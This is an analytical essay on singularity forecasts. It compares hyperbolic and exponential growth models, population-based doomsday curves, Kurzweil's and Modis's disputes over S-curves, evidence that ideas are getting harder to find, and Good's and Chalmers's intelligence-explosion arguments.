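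The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extended this sequence by halving the interval each time: 14 years, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth step, all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours. Bess called the result absurd and took it as proof that exponential growth cannot last in practice. But the rate of progress in his sequence grows hyperbolically, not exponentially. The intervals never add up to more than 28 years, however many steps he takes, so progress becomes infinite in 2028.

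A rate that doubles every ten years behaves differently. Measured in years of progress at the 2000 rate, the total after t years is

P = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1)

Setting P to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives the length of each block.

| Block of "20 years" | Rate doubles every ten years | Bess's halving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 years | 14 years |
| Second | 6.6 years | 7 years |
| Third | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
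| Fourth | 3.4 years | 1.75 years |
| Fifth | 2.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Infinite progress | Never | 2028 |

The first two rows are similar, which explains the confusion. After that, the blocks in the middle column shrink more and more slowly. The nth block takes roughly 14.4/n years, and the total time has no upper limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has none.

Kurzweil's text supports the exponential reading. He states the doubling period and forecasts about 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, a finite total that would be impossible if progress became infinite in 2028. In a talk summarised as *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he predicted 10,000 years' worth of change over the next 90 years and 20,000 over the next 100, which fits a quantity that doubles every decade. Bess's reading rests only on the figures of 14 and seven years, which Kurzweil never continued into a longer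 series.

Kurzweil was careless with the figures, though. With smooth growth, the twentieth century comes to about 14 years of progress and the twenty-first to about 14,800. Counting each full decade at the rate reached in its last year gives his totals of 20 and 20,000. His 14 and seven years are closer to the 15 and 7.5 given by counting each decade at the rate of its first year. Part of Bess's complaint still holds after the correction, because on the exponential reading a twentieth century's worth of change still fits into eight hours, but in about 2145.

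Kurzweil's milestone chart, however, does imply an end date. In the equation Korotayev fitted to Modis's dates, the gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time left before 2029, so events would become infinitely frequent in that year. Kurzweil therefore described exponential growth in words and equations but illustrated it with a chart whose straight line represents hyperbolic growth.

### More people, more ideas

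A forecaster who wants a finite end date needs a reason for φ to be greater than 1. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived such a reason from two old ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that the food supply limits population, so better technology leads to more people. Later economists argued that more people produce more inventions, because inventing something costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

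In Kremer's simplest model, A is the level of technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed.

1. Output is Y = A × p^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Each additional worker adds less than the last because land is limited. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which falls as population rises.
2. Population grows until income per person falls to ȳ, the level at which births and deaths balance. Solving for p gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).
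3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate gp.

From point 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, for example, technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. Combining this with point 3 gives a population growth rate of gp/(1−α), or

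dp/dt = cp², where c = g/(1−α)

Dividing both sides by p² and integrating gives 1/p₀ − 1/p = ct. This rearranges to the hyperbola p = 1/(c(t* − t)), with t* = 1/(cp₀). The end date appears because inventions increase the number of inventors. Neither half of the loop is explosive alone. With a constant population, for example, the third assumption produces ordinary exponential growth in technology.

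The model still yields an end date under a much weaker assumption about invention, provided that population keeps rising whenever technology improves. If each new idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, later inventions matter proportionally less. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^α, which makes φ equal to 1 + α, or about 1.67.

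Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back to one million BC. The growth rate rose from about 0.0003 per cent a year at the start to about 2 per cent in the 1960s, and it was broadly proportional to population, as the model predicts. But the rise was uneven. Population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 500 BC, then more slowly until about AD 1000, although the number of people had increased fivefold. Two thousand years without acceleration is a long interruption for a supposedly self-reinforcing process, even if the hyperbola fits the longer record.

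The oldest estimates are also weak. Robin Hanson (2000) noted that the three for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BC came from an article by Edward Deevey that cited no sources for them and was not peer-reviewed.

Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on those estimates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If population drives invention, the regions that started with more people should have developed faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their populations. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population. But the comparison supports the claim that population drives invention, which a curve fitted to world population cannot do.

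### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had fitted such a curve long before Kremer explained it. In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in November 1960, they calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date.

They began with the logistic curve, which biologists used for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Such creatures compete for limited food, so their growth slows as they become more numerous. Humans can communicate and cooperate, and the authors suggested that a larger population might therefore be better at overcoming its environment. They let the growth rate rise with a power of population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

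N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. In terms of the general equation, φ is about 2.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's simplest model. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average.

The exact day was partly a joke. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and rounding leaves several possible days. The authors chose Friday the thirteenth, which is also von Foerster's 115th birthday. Their estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

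They were more serious about the stability of the forecast. They claimed that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Projecting the remaining 68 years extended their nearly two thousand years of data by only about 4 per cent, but it took the population from three billion to infinity.

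The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures up to 1990 are those Kremer used, and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
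| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's population forecast was too low. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) estimates that the formula overtook the actual population in about 1993. In 1990, the formula's record would have looked excellent.

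The formula's growth rate was already wrong by then. In the 1960s the formula implied growth of 1.6 per cent a year, but population grew by 2.0 per cent. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9 per cent. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4 per cent, while the actual rate fell to 1.8. Population stayed above the curve for another decade only because of its earlier lead. A change in what drives growth can therefore go unnoticed for years in a chart of totals.

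By 2002 the formula required population growth of 4 per cent a year, about the fastest that any country has reached through births alone. At the start of 2025 it required 53 per cent. Even if the end date moves to 2032, the latest year within the margin of error, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the true number.

The formula failed because birth rates fell. According to International Business Times UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Kremer's model shows why this removes the end date. The model assumes that people respond to better technology by having more surviving children until income returns to its old level. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children instead, and better technology raised incomes. Kremer included this change in a fuller version of his model, in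 which population takes time to catch up with technology, so income gradually rises until it is high enough to slow population growth.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that halving the birth rate would prevent doomsday. They thought this would require a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families. Some governments applied pressure, most harshly in China and India, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried to lower it. This counts against the idea that technology alone determines how society changes.

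The forecast returned to the news in 2026 as the date approached. Enikos.gr, a Greek news site, quoted Ilya Nikitin, an independent researcher who had also calculated 96 billion people for 2025. He explained that fitting a model to the past does not prove that the same mechanism will continue.

### Henry Adams and the year 2025

The American historian Henry Adams had earlier forecast almost the same year by a different method. In 1904 he proposed a "law of acceleration". He estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and took this as a measure of progress in general. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended the law to human thought and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

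Adams got his dates from a second rule, in the essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909). His first rule, based on coal, could not have given a date, because a quantity that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite. In the essay, he divided history into phases and assumed that each lasts for the square root of the number of years in the one before. If a mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase should last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, until 1921, when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last a century longer, in which case the next two phases would take 20 years and four and a half, and the series would end around 2025.

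Adams's square-root rule does not produce an end date. Repeated square roots approach 1, not zero, so the phases after 1921 would last about two years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and continue indefinitely at roughly a year each. Adams reached a limit because he stopped after the ethereal phase. The rule also depends on the unit of time. Measured in months, the 300-year mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years.

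Even the coal trend soon broke down. If the power from coal had kept doubling every decade after 1900, it would have grown nearly 6,000-fold in 125 years. World coal output is now only ten or twelve times what it was in 1900, and modern power stations get a few times more work from each tonne.

### Later dates

After population had begun to depart from von Foerster's curve, several researchers fitted curves that also reach infinity at a finite date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) examined population, economic output and stock-market indices. Its curves allowed for oscillations that speed up as the end date approaches, a pattern physicists observe in materials about to break. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) used estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. His model included random shocks, so it produced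 a range of possible futures instead of a single curve.

| Fit | What it measures | Date of the infinite point |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic output | 2052, plus or minus 10 years |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | Time between milestones | 2029 |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | Time between milestones | 2027 |
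| Roodman | Gross world product | 2047 (median) |

The error ranges describe how precisely the data determine the date if the chosen curve is correct. They do not account for the possibility that the curve is wrong, which was the mistake in 1960. The ranges for the two population fits lie nearly ten years apart, even though both studies used much of the same history.

Slower growth tends to move a hyperbola's end date later. If von Foerster's other constants are kept and only his date is recalculated, the population of 1960 gives an infinite point in about 2022, that of 2000 gives 2030, and that of 2025 gives 2047. The date moved eight years later over the first 40 years and another 17 over the next 25. If the process were really approaching a fixed date, the calculation would keep giving the same one.

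Fits to historical turning points can rest on very little data. Sandberg mentions an equation for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, which the astronomer Gerald Hawkins based on five data points. Each interval is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. Another group found an accelerating rhythm in Western economic crises that converges around 2080.

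The same long record of economic growth also fits curves with no end date. Hanson described it as three periods of exponential growth, in which the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. According to Sandberg, a hyperbola fitted Hanson's data less well. Hanson thought the growth rate could jump again in the twenty-first century if each period lasts for a similar number of doublings, but two earlier jumps are little evidence for dating a third.

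### What an infinite point means

Nobody expects an infinite population or infinite economic output. A 2023 article in *Philosophy & Technology* used this to pose a trilemma for singularitarians: the term "technological singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical one or none, and each possibility is a problem for them.

Taken literally, a singularity is a point where an equation stops working. The article compares this with water going down a drain. In a simple formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, which implies infinite speed at the centre. Such infinities occur in theories but probably never in nature, so a singularity of this sort will not happen.

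If "singularity" is a metaphor for enormous technological change, the claim that one is near depends on evidence of accelerating trends. But data that fit an exponential curve may fit a logistic curve equally well, so they cannot show that the change is coming. If the term has no meaning, neither does the claim. The article concludes that researchers should abandon the concept.

Sandberg reports a common reply from Johansen and Sornette, who agreed that such infinities do not exist in reality but argued that they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". In the drain example, the formula fails near the centre because the water stops circling and falls down the hole. An infinite point in a growth curve can likewise indicate roughly when the forces behind a trend must give way to others. Sandberg adds that a growth model should be judged by how well it describes the past and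 present, since no model has to hold for all time.

The metaphorical case is stronger. As the logistic table shows, early data cannot separate continued growth from growth that is about to slow. The article also follows Modis in appealing to a natural law of logistic growth, but the data it calls inconclusive are no better at establishing a ceiling than at ruling one out. It shows that past acceleration is insufficient evidence for a singularity, but not that a singularity is unlikely.

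The weakest criticism is that "singularity" is meaningless. The word has too many meanings, but several of them are clear enough to be proved wrong. For instance, people will be able to check Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030. A writer who makes the same prediction without using the word still has to defend it.

Reading the infinite point as a change of regime preserves the mathematics but makes the forecast considerably weaker. The population curve did indicate such a change. Johansen and Sornette noted that growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their predicted date, and concluded that the transition had already begun. But the new regime was slower growth. Sandberg describes a similar result from the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who kept the rule that growth depends on the square of population and added the limits of human reproduction. This replaced the infinite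 point with a turning point around 2000, after which growth slows. Korotayev likewise interprets 2027 and 2029 as dates when the pace of change begins to fall. Someone who expects machines to take over invention can read the same dates as the start of faster change, and the equation is equally compatible with both readings.

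## Whether new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones

Every method has limits. Engineers can make a valve only so small and a propeller turn only so fast, and past that point more effort brings little improvement. Step 3 of the trajectory argument is the claim that a better method then takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing even though each technology levels off. Kurzweil turned this claim into a general law. Modis objected that the succession of methods itself has a ceiling, and economists challenged the claim with the finding that each further improvement takes more research than the one before.

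### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil stated the law in his 2001 essay as a set of claims about any evolutionary process, whether biological or technological:

1. The better methods that one stage produces help to create the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially too.
3. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of growth itself begins to grow.
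4. Each particular method, which he calls a paradigm, supports exponential growth only until it has exhausted its potential. A new method then takes over and exponential growth continues.

Each method therefore follows an S-curve, and Kurzweil expects the sum of these curves to be exponential.

He anticipated the objection that growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food. In his view, an evolutionary process draws on two practically unlimited resources. One is the tools left by earlier stages, such as the design software that engineers use to build the next computers. The other is variety in the environment, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but expected these limits to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

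Better tools make it easier to search for a new method, but they cannot guarantee that a better one exists or that anyone will find it before the old one stops improving.

### From relays to integrated circuits

Kurzweil's main example is his series for computation per dollar, which covers 49 machines and five methods. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists the methods in order. The examples in the table are his, and the last column adds the main obstacle engineers met with each method.

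| Method | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines for the 1890 US census | Heavy moving parts |
| Relays | British wartime codebreaking | Metal contacts that have to open and close |
| Valves (vacuum tubes) | The computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election | Heat, size and burnt-out valves |
| Separate transistors | Machines for the first space launches | Thousands of parts to wire together |
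| Integrated circuits | Personal computers | Parts approaching the size of atoms |

In a talk published by Edge, an online magazine, Kurzweil described how engineers kept shrinking valves until they could get no further. By then the transistor was already available. Bell Laboratories had built the first one in December 1947, less than two years after the unveiling of ENIAC, a computer with about 18,000 valves. Computing got the transistor on time partly because the telephone company that owned Bell Laboratories wanted better amplifiers and switches and had paid for the work.

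Computing is also unusually well suited to such replacements, because anything that switches reliably between two states can represent a 0 or a 1. Engineers could therefore move from metal contacts to silicon without changing what the machine does. Kurzweil claims that the law applies to all technology, but in other fields the succession has sometimes failed. Jet airliners replaced propeller aircraft on long routes, and the supersonic Concorde was available to replace the slower jets. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive for most travellers, and no faster airliner has followed it.

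Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. The Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised a talk in which he named molecular computing and carbon nanotubes as the replacements. In 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor from nanotubes, but it had about 14,000 transistors, while the silicon chip in a new phone had more than eight billion.

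Manufacturers have used the third dimension by stacking memory cells in hundreds of layers and placing chips on top of each other, but they still make these devices from silicon transistors. Computing power kept growing after 2019 because engineers pushed the fifth method further than Kurzweil had thought possible, so whether a sixth can replace it has yet to be tested.

### Adding up the S-curves

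A small calculation shows what the law requires. Suppose that each method contributes

K / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − m)))

where K is its ceiling, t is the year and m is the year in which it reaches half its ceiling. The first method has a ceiling of 10 and reaches half of it in year 10. The table gives the total for all methods under four assumptions about the successors.

| Year | Every 10 years, each ceiling 10 times higher | Every 10 years, equal ceilings | Each ceiling 10 times higher, each wait twice as long | As in the first case, but no fourth method |
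|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 67 | 15 | 60 | 67 |
| 30 | 681 | 25 | 116 | 609 |
| 40 | 6,820 | 35 | 610 | 1,103 |
| 50 | 68,200 | 45 | 1,103 | 1,110 |

Only the first case is exponential. If each new method adds the same amount as the last, the total rises in a straight line. If each new method is ten times better than the last but takes twice as long to arrive, the total keeps growing at a falling percentage rate. If no fourth method appears, the total stops just above 1,100.

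The exponential growth therefore comes entirely from the schedule of successors. If a new technology arrives every D years and each ceiling is c times the last, the total doubles every D × ln 2 / ln c years, or about three years in the first case. Kurzweil's law assumes such a schedule. Past successions are evidence that the schedule has held in computing, but adding up S-curves gives no further reason to expect it to continue.

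Growth that is faster than exponential requires innovations to arrive at ever shorter intervals. Sandberg describes a model of cities by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which wealth and invention rise more than proportionally with population. A city of size X produces wealth in proportion to X^β, with β greater than 1. Its growth would become infinite at a finite date, but it runs short of resources first and collapses unless an innovation raises the limit. The time available for the next innovation is proportional to 1/X^(β−1). If β is 1.15, for example, a city that has grown tenfold has about 30 per cent less time to find the next one.

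### Modis's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Modis thinks the combined growth of successive technologies also follows an S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he held that every exponential curve describing a real growth process is part of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that small S-curves, such as those of successive technologies, often add up to a larger one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each wave was followed by another until the whole process was complete. For technology and evolution in general, Modis fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones and found that change had been fastest in the mid-1990s. That would put the present just past the midpoint, with change slowing from now on. Since the curve is symmetrical and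 begins with the Big Bang, it also implies that the universe will end in about 15 billion years, though 28 dates are weak evidence for such a prediction.

Kurzweil takes shorter intervals between new technologies as a sign of acceleration, but in Modis's model of cascading S-curves they can be a sign of exhaustion. In that model, product lifetimes are longest in the middle of the overall process and shrink as it approaches its ceiling. Modis gives the example of a worker loading computers onto lorries who notices that the model names change three times as often as before. The worker could infer that the underlying technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. Modis's milestone curve has the reverse pattern, with the shortest intervals at the midpoint, because he assumes there that every milestone is equally important. On that curve, shortening intervals would mean that the process is approaching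 its midpoint rather than its ceiling.

Kurzweil agrees that growth must level off eventually. Fisher and Severini report that he says he and Modis disagree only about how long this will take. Sandberg argues that anything that uses matter cannot grow exponentially forever, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time. Knowledge might have no such limit, unless the number of useful facts about nature is finite. However, a limit reached in 2300 would not prevent a singularity in 2045.

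### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential curve it initially followed is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the logistic curve's value. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is 15 per cent. A forecaster whose data contain errors of 15 per cent could therefore mistake logistic growth for exponential growth until it had reached about an eighth of its ceiling.

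In practice, the difference between an exponential and a logistic curve takes longer to appear, because the forecaster does not know the original exponential and has to estimate it from the same data. When the data first fall below the original exponential, a slightly slower one can still fit them. Modis found that an exponential fitted total American oil production from 1859 until 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did. By 1951, the logistic curve had reached about 20 per cent of its ceiling.

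The ceiling also depends heavily on the period the forecaster chooses. Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and the curve stays below ten billion throughout this century. When he fitted one to population at 50-year intervals from the time of Christ to 2000, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion in about 2700. He gave an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent for the larger figure, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than 170.

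Modis nevertheless tried to estimate how much growth remained. Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis replied that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final level, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's final height may still be eaten by rabbits. He added that growth visibly departs from an exponential once it passes about 13 per cent of that level. By this reasoning, if technology is now at the knee, it can grow only by a factor of about seven to ten.

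The rule about seedlings does not hold for computer chips. Computers had already changed banks, offices and factories by 1989, when Intel released its 486 processor with 1.2 million transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 77,000 times as many.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

In 2012 Modis expected at most three more doublings in the number of transistors on a processor, an eightfold rise. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson chip, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. The M3 Max has nearly four times that many. This implies a doubling about every two and a quarter years since Poulson, close to the old trend, although the comparison favors continued growth because the M3 Max combines a processor and a graphics unit.

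Modis's forecast for the Internet failed in a simpler case, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent. In 2005 he fitted a logistic curve to the number of users and concluded that American use would level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini give a current figure of about 92 per cent and note that Modis had presented his estimate as notional. In 2012 he still wrote that the United States had reached its ceiling, and that use outside America and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent within ten years. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. Growth did slow as use became common, but the fitted curve put the American ceiling about 20 points too low.

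If oil extraction followed a logistic curve, annual production would fall after the midpoint and never recover. American production did fall from its 1970 peak until 2008, but horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then raised it past the old record in 2018. This supports Kurzweil's claim that new methods replace exhausted ones, though they can arrive late, since production stayed below its 1970 peak for nearly half a century.

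Modis has also had successes. He fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when many forecasters feared unlimited spread, and predicted that they would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the late 1990s. The data followed his curve until 1995, after which better drugs reduced deaths. S-curves can therefore forecast a single process well when nothing changes its ceiling. Step 3 is about whether inventors will change the ceiling, and a curve fitted to the old method cannot show whether they will.

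### More researchers for each doubling

Even if successors keep arriving, people have to find them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. They started from an identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research. Its measures of technology vary by field and include the number of transistors on a chip, crop yields, new drugs and years of life saved. For the economy as a whole, it uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

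Research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year, which halves it every 13 years. Achieving the doubling described by Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In drug development, productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007 and then partly recovered.

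These figures are compatible with steady exponential growth because the number of researchers also grew exponentially. Suppose that technology A becomes harder to improve as it advances, so that with S researchers

(dA/dt)/A = θS / A^b

where θ is a constant and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rate stays constant if S rises in proportion to A^b. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed about 14 per cent more research than the last, which makes b about 0.2.

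If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation would become dA/dt = gA^(1−b), which belongs to the family of curves from the previous section, with φ at about 0.8. Growth would have slowed continually, and by 2014 chips would have improved about a thousandfold instead of more than two-million-fold. The exponential growth in chip performance therefore reflects the expansion of the industry as well as the inventiveness of its engineers. The industry used a shared roadmap to coordinate that expansion.

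Fisher and Severini think believers in a transformation would expect research productivity to rise, contrary to this finding. But Kurzweil's law is mainly about output, and its third claim is that people will put more resources into a successful technology. He expected the extra resources to make growth accelerate. Bloom and colleagues found that the extra resources were needed just to keep growth from slowing. This contradicts his claim of double exponential growth but is consistent with ordinary exponential growth.

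A common objection to the study is that it counts each doubling as the same amount of output, so the step from 2,000 to 4,000 transistors equals the step from two billion to four billion. If productivity is instead measured by transistors added per researcher, it has risen more than 100,000-fold since 1971. But the proportional measure is the right one for Kurzweil's law, because he claims that technology keeps multiplying by a constant factor.

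In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed patents and output at American firms over 46 years. They found that researchers had become more productive at obtaining patents and that the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, part of the fall that Bloom and colleagues measured in the whole economy has causes outside research. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms can divide one invention among several patents. The study's findings also don't affect the figures for chips, because those compare research directly with a physical result.

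If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, maintaining growth until 2045 will take less than three times today's research effort, and maintaining it for a century will take about 200 times today's effort. Countries can train more scientists for some time, but about one American worker in a hundred is already a researcher, so people alone cannot supply a 200-fold increase. This is one reason advocates of a singularity emphasize machines that can do research.

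### Three possible worlds

Fisher and Severini place these disputes within a wider division over AI between "transformationalists", who expect it to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it will. Both groups include strong and weak versions. A weak skeptic such as Modis accepts long-range forecasting but prefers a different curve. A strong skeptic rejects such forecasts or gives them little weight. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

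According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological growth will take. For the last question they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold other work back. A slow-moving industry can become a bottleneck for every industry that depends on its products. The comparison gives three possible worlds:

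- **Stagnation:** bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, and each new advance takes more time and effort.
- **Steady state:** bottlenecks become harder, but new ideas keep pace with them.
- **Singularity:** innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, and each one makes the next cheaper.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate cannot be reduced to empirical questions. They are right about whether progress has a final limit, because no measurement of existing technologies can show whether an undiscovered one will replace them. Anyone who fits a logistic or an exponential curve has already assumed an answer.

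The time frame also matters as much as they suggest. In the table of summed S-curves, a forecaster in year 20 cannot tell the first case from the one with no fourth method. Choosing the wrong case produces an error of about 12 per cent after ten years, but a 61-fold error after 30. Acemoglu's ten-year limit therefore avoids most of the disagreement but does not resolve it.

But the evidence narrows the choice more than their conclusion implies. Modis predicted definite ceilings for the Internet and for transistors, and both predictions failed. So did Kurzweil's prediction that computing per dollar would double every year. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas in chips became harder to find while output kept doubling, which is a steady state by Fisher and Severini's definition. Kurzweil would call the same record accelerating returns, because growth at a constant percentage adds a larger amount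 every year. The two sides could therefore settle some of their disagreement by stating whether they mean absolute or percentage growth.

Forecasters can also measure how much research each further doubling takes. If a singularity were coming, that amount would fall, but for chips it rose by about 14 per cent per doubling for four decades. A lasting fall would be evidence that innovations had begun to outpace bottlenecks, as long as the measure of research included the work and cost of machines.

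## Whether machine intelligence closes the loop

Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, and no country can add people that fast for a century. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, but people chose the problems and had most of the ideas. According to step 4 of the trajectory argument, machines will take over enough of this work to remove the limit set by the number of researchers. Better machines would then do more and better research, which would produce better machines, so progress would speed itself up.

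### Good's argument

Good began his 1965 argument by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine. If someone did, it could by definition design better machines than people can. The last step, an intelligence explosion, does not follow, because the machine might still be unable to design one better than itself.

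The philosopher David Chalmers closed part of this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, he reasoned, then it is something people are able to design. If the machine can design better machines than people can, it can therefore design one better than itself. Similar reasoning leads from this second generation to a third, but it does not establish how large each improvement will be.

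Good's definition also compares the machine with individuals. Companies use hundreds of engineers to build AI systems, so a machine that outdid any one of them would not necessarily outdo the team. Its owner could run many copies, but then the argument depends on the number of machines as well as their intelligence.

In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He assumed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gave computers a likely million-fold advantage over the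 brain in pulse rate, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also need to do a huge number of things in parallel.

### Gains in speed and gains in intelligence

Chalmers rebuilt the argument around three levels of machine intelligence. AI matches an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

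| Claim | Chalmers's reason | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI will exist within centuries | The brain is a machine that people can eventually simulate, and evolution produced intelligence without foresight | The brain relies on processes that nobody can copy |
| AI+ will follow within decades | Engineers can usually improve a method that works | The method cannot be extended: a more exact copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain |
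| AI++ will follow within decades | A more intelligent designer can build a more intelligent machine | Each improvement is smaller than the one before |

All three claims include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers therefore leaves open the possibility that society could stop the process, which step 5 of the trajectory argument rules out.

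He also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that every two years of design work doubles the speed of computers, and that human-level machines do the designing. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... never exceeds four, so speed becomes infinite within four years, although no machine is smarter than a person. An intelligence explosion could also happen without any gain in speed, if each generation took equally long to design but was smarter than the last.

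The speed explosion depends on the assumption that only design work takes time. A faster designer does not make a chip factory run faster. The table shows what happens if manufacturing each new generation also takes six months.

| Doublings of speed | Time with design work only | Time with six months of manufacturing per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 5 years |
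| 5 | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 20 | 4 years | 14 years |
| Infinitely many | 4 years | Never |

With manufacturing included, speed settles into doubling about every six months. This is much faster than Moore's law, but the growth is exponential, so speed never reaches infinity at a finite date.

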